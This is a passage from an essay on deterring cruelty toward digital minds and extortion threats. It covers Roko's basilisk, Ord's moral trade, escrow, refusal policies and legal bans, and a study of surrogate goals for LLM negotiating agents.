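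The usual reasons for carrying out threats don't apply to Roko's basilisk either. An AI that already rules the world has no later targets to impress, and it couldn't have shown anyone a binding commitment before it existed. An ordinary extortionist is alive at the same time as the target, can prove a commitment and may expect to make more threats. The objection that punishment wastes resources is therefore convincing against the basilisk but much weaker against ordinary extortion.

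### Paying people to abstain

Someone who objects to cruelty can also make an offer without first being threatened. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes trades that are possible only because people have different moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria, a vegetarian, cares about animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he gives up meat, and both think the world is better for it. Ord adds that Victoria could also pay people to become vegetarians.

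Similar payments would raise the opportunity cost of cruelty. Suppose that tormenting a digital mind for a year is worth $30,000 to a data centre owner, who could rent out the same machine for $25,842. The owner gains $4,158 by choosing torment over rent. If an objector offers $5,000 a year to abstain, the owner does better by accepting and renting out the machine. After a thousandfold fall in rents, the owner would lose only $26 in rent by choosing torment. The objector could still deter the owner, but only by paying nearly $30,000 every year.

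Payments to abstain work best on people with only a weak desire to be cruel. Someone who would torment a mind out of boredom might stop for a small sum. Ord thinks moral trade could greatly reduce acts that bring little benefit to those who do them but that others consider terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill are similarly hopeful that if treating digital minds well costs little, a minority who care about them could persuade an indifferent majority to do it by offering something in return.

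The buyer has to know that the seller is keeping the bargain. Ord suggests that both sides could put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheat. With a large enough deposit, this could work even if cheats were hard to catch. If the seller would gain $4,158 by cheating and ran a 1% risk of detection, a deposit of more than $415,800 would be enough to deter them. But the chance of detecting a simulation on a private machine might be close to zero, and then no affordable deposit would be enough.

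The buyer also has to believe that the seller would otherwise have gone ahead. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and he thinks contract law can do nothing to secure it. Anyone with a suitable computer could claim to be planning a torture simulation and offer to cancel it for a fee.

### Sellers who refuse, and sellers who pretend

A person who feels a sacred duty to punish may take an offer of money as an insult, and many objectors would feel just as strongly about paying a torturer. Ord suggests that a special currency, which people could exchange only for other moral services, might make such trades less uncomfortable. Offers that don't involve money may work better than those that do. Ginges and his colleagues found that the Israelis and Palestinians they studied were less hostile to a deal when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

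Trade fails completely with an actor that wants only to cause as much cruelty as possible. Suppose it owns 100 units of resources and plans to spend them all on torment. If an objector pays it two units to leave one unused, it will spend 101 units on torment instead of 100. The objector could insist on a contract that forbids all torment, but then the actor would have no use for the payment.

More generally, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect actors with linear preferences to gain little from trade, because each will usually have its own best use for every resource. They see an exception where one use can satisfy both sides. For example, if one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create a society whose members have both. A group that wants minds to be happy cannot reach such a compromise with a group that wants the same minds to suffer.

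Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. Ord observes that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Similarly, trappers in parts of Asia catch wild birds to sell to people who release them to gain religious merit. Someone with no interest in cruelty might likewise set up a torture simulation in the hope that others will pay to have it shut down.

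An owner who threatens to run such simulations only to get paid is practising extortion, whereas a sadist who gives up a real plan in return for money is trading. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the difference is what the owner would have done by default. The buyer sees the same offer in both cases and may be unable to tell them apart.

Ord doubts that perverse incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed that the offers made things worse. His argument is more convincing for general offers than for payments to save a particular victim. A compassionate person who could end a mind's torment today by paying might do so even knowing that it would encourage others, because future victims are less certain than the present one.

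### Bans, refusal and agreements

Many countries already punish extortion and often treat a threat to commit a crime as a crime itself. A country that banned cruelty to digital minds could therefore punish threats of such cruelty under similar laws. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that existing laws don't prohibit every threat that could destroy something of value, which suggests it is hard to define such threats objectively. A ban also needs an authority to enforce it, and they aren't sure that groups with different values would all accept such an authority or that it would last.

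Most actors would gain from rules against extortion if they didn't know whether they would make threats or receive them, but each would still prefer that others enforce the rules. An actor confident that it would only make threats would have no reason to agree to them.

Targets can adopt a policy of refusal without anyone else's agreement. The United States, for example, has publicly said that it doesn't give in to ransom demands from terrorists. Its refusal is easier to believe because it would lose credibility by paying. A less rigid policy is to give in so rarely that threateners can expect to lose more than they gain. If *G* is 100 and *C* is 0.001, that means giving in to fewer than one in 100,000 threats. Under either policy, if a threatener tests it, the target has to let the victims suffer.

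Another approach is to make executed threats harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Bob's AI agent negotiates for him and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob can give the agent a surrogate goal by making it care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she follows through, Bob loses nothing. An agent that represents someone who cares about digital minds could have the same surrogate goal, so that a threatener would burn money instead of tormenting anyone.

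Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea in 101 scenarios, using older language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Splitting the task into three steps worked much better. The model first checked whether a message contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally answered the new version with no record of the original. Further training was about as effective but had more side effects. The trained models changed their behaviour by about 9% in situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, compared with at most 5% for the three-step method.

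Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* acknowledges that surrogate goals don't make extortion unprofitable, because a target that yields still loses its resources. The threatener also has to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that actors may make higher demands once they expect conflict to do less harm, so others may agree to such arrangements only if they can rule this out. Surrogate goals work only on threateners like Alice, who don't care whether anyone suffers. A sadist or someone seeking revenge would have no reason to burn the money instead.
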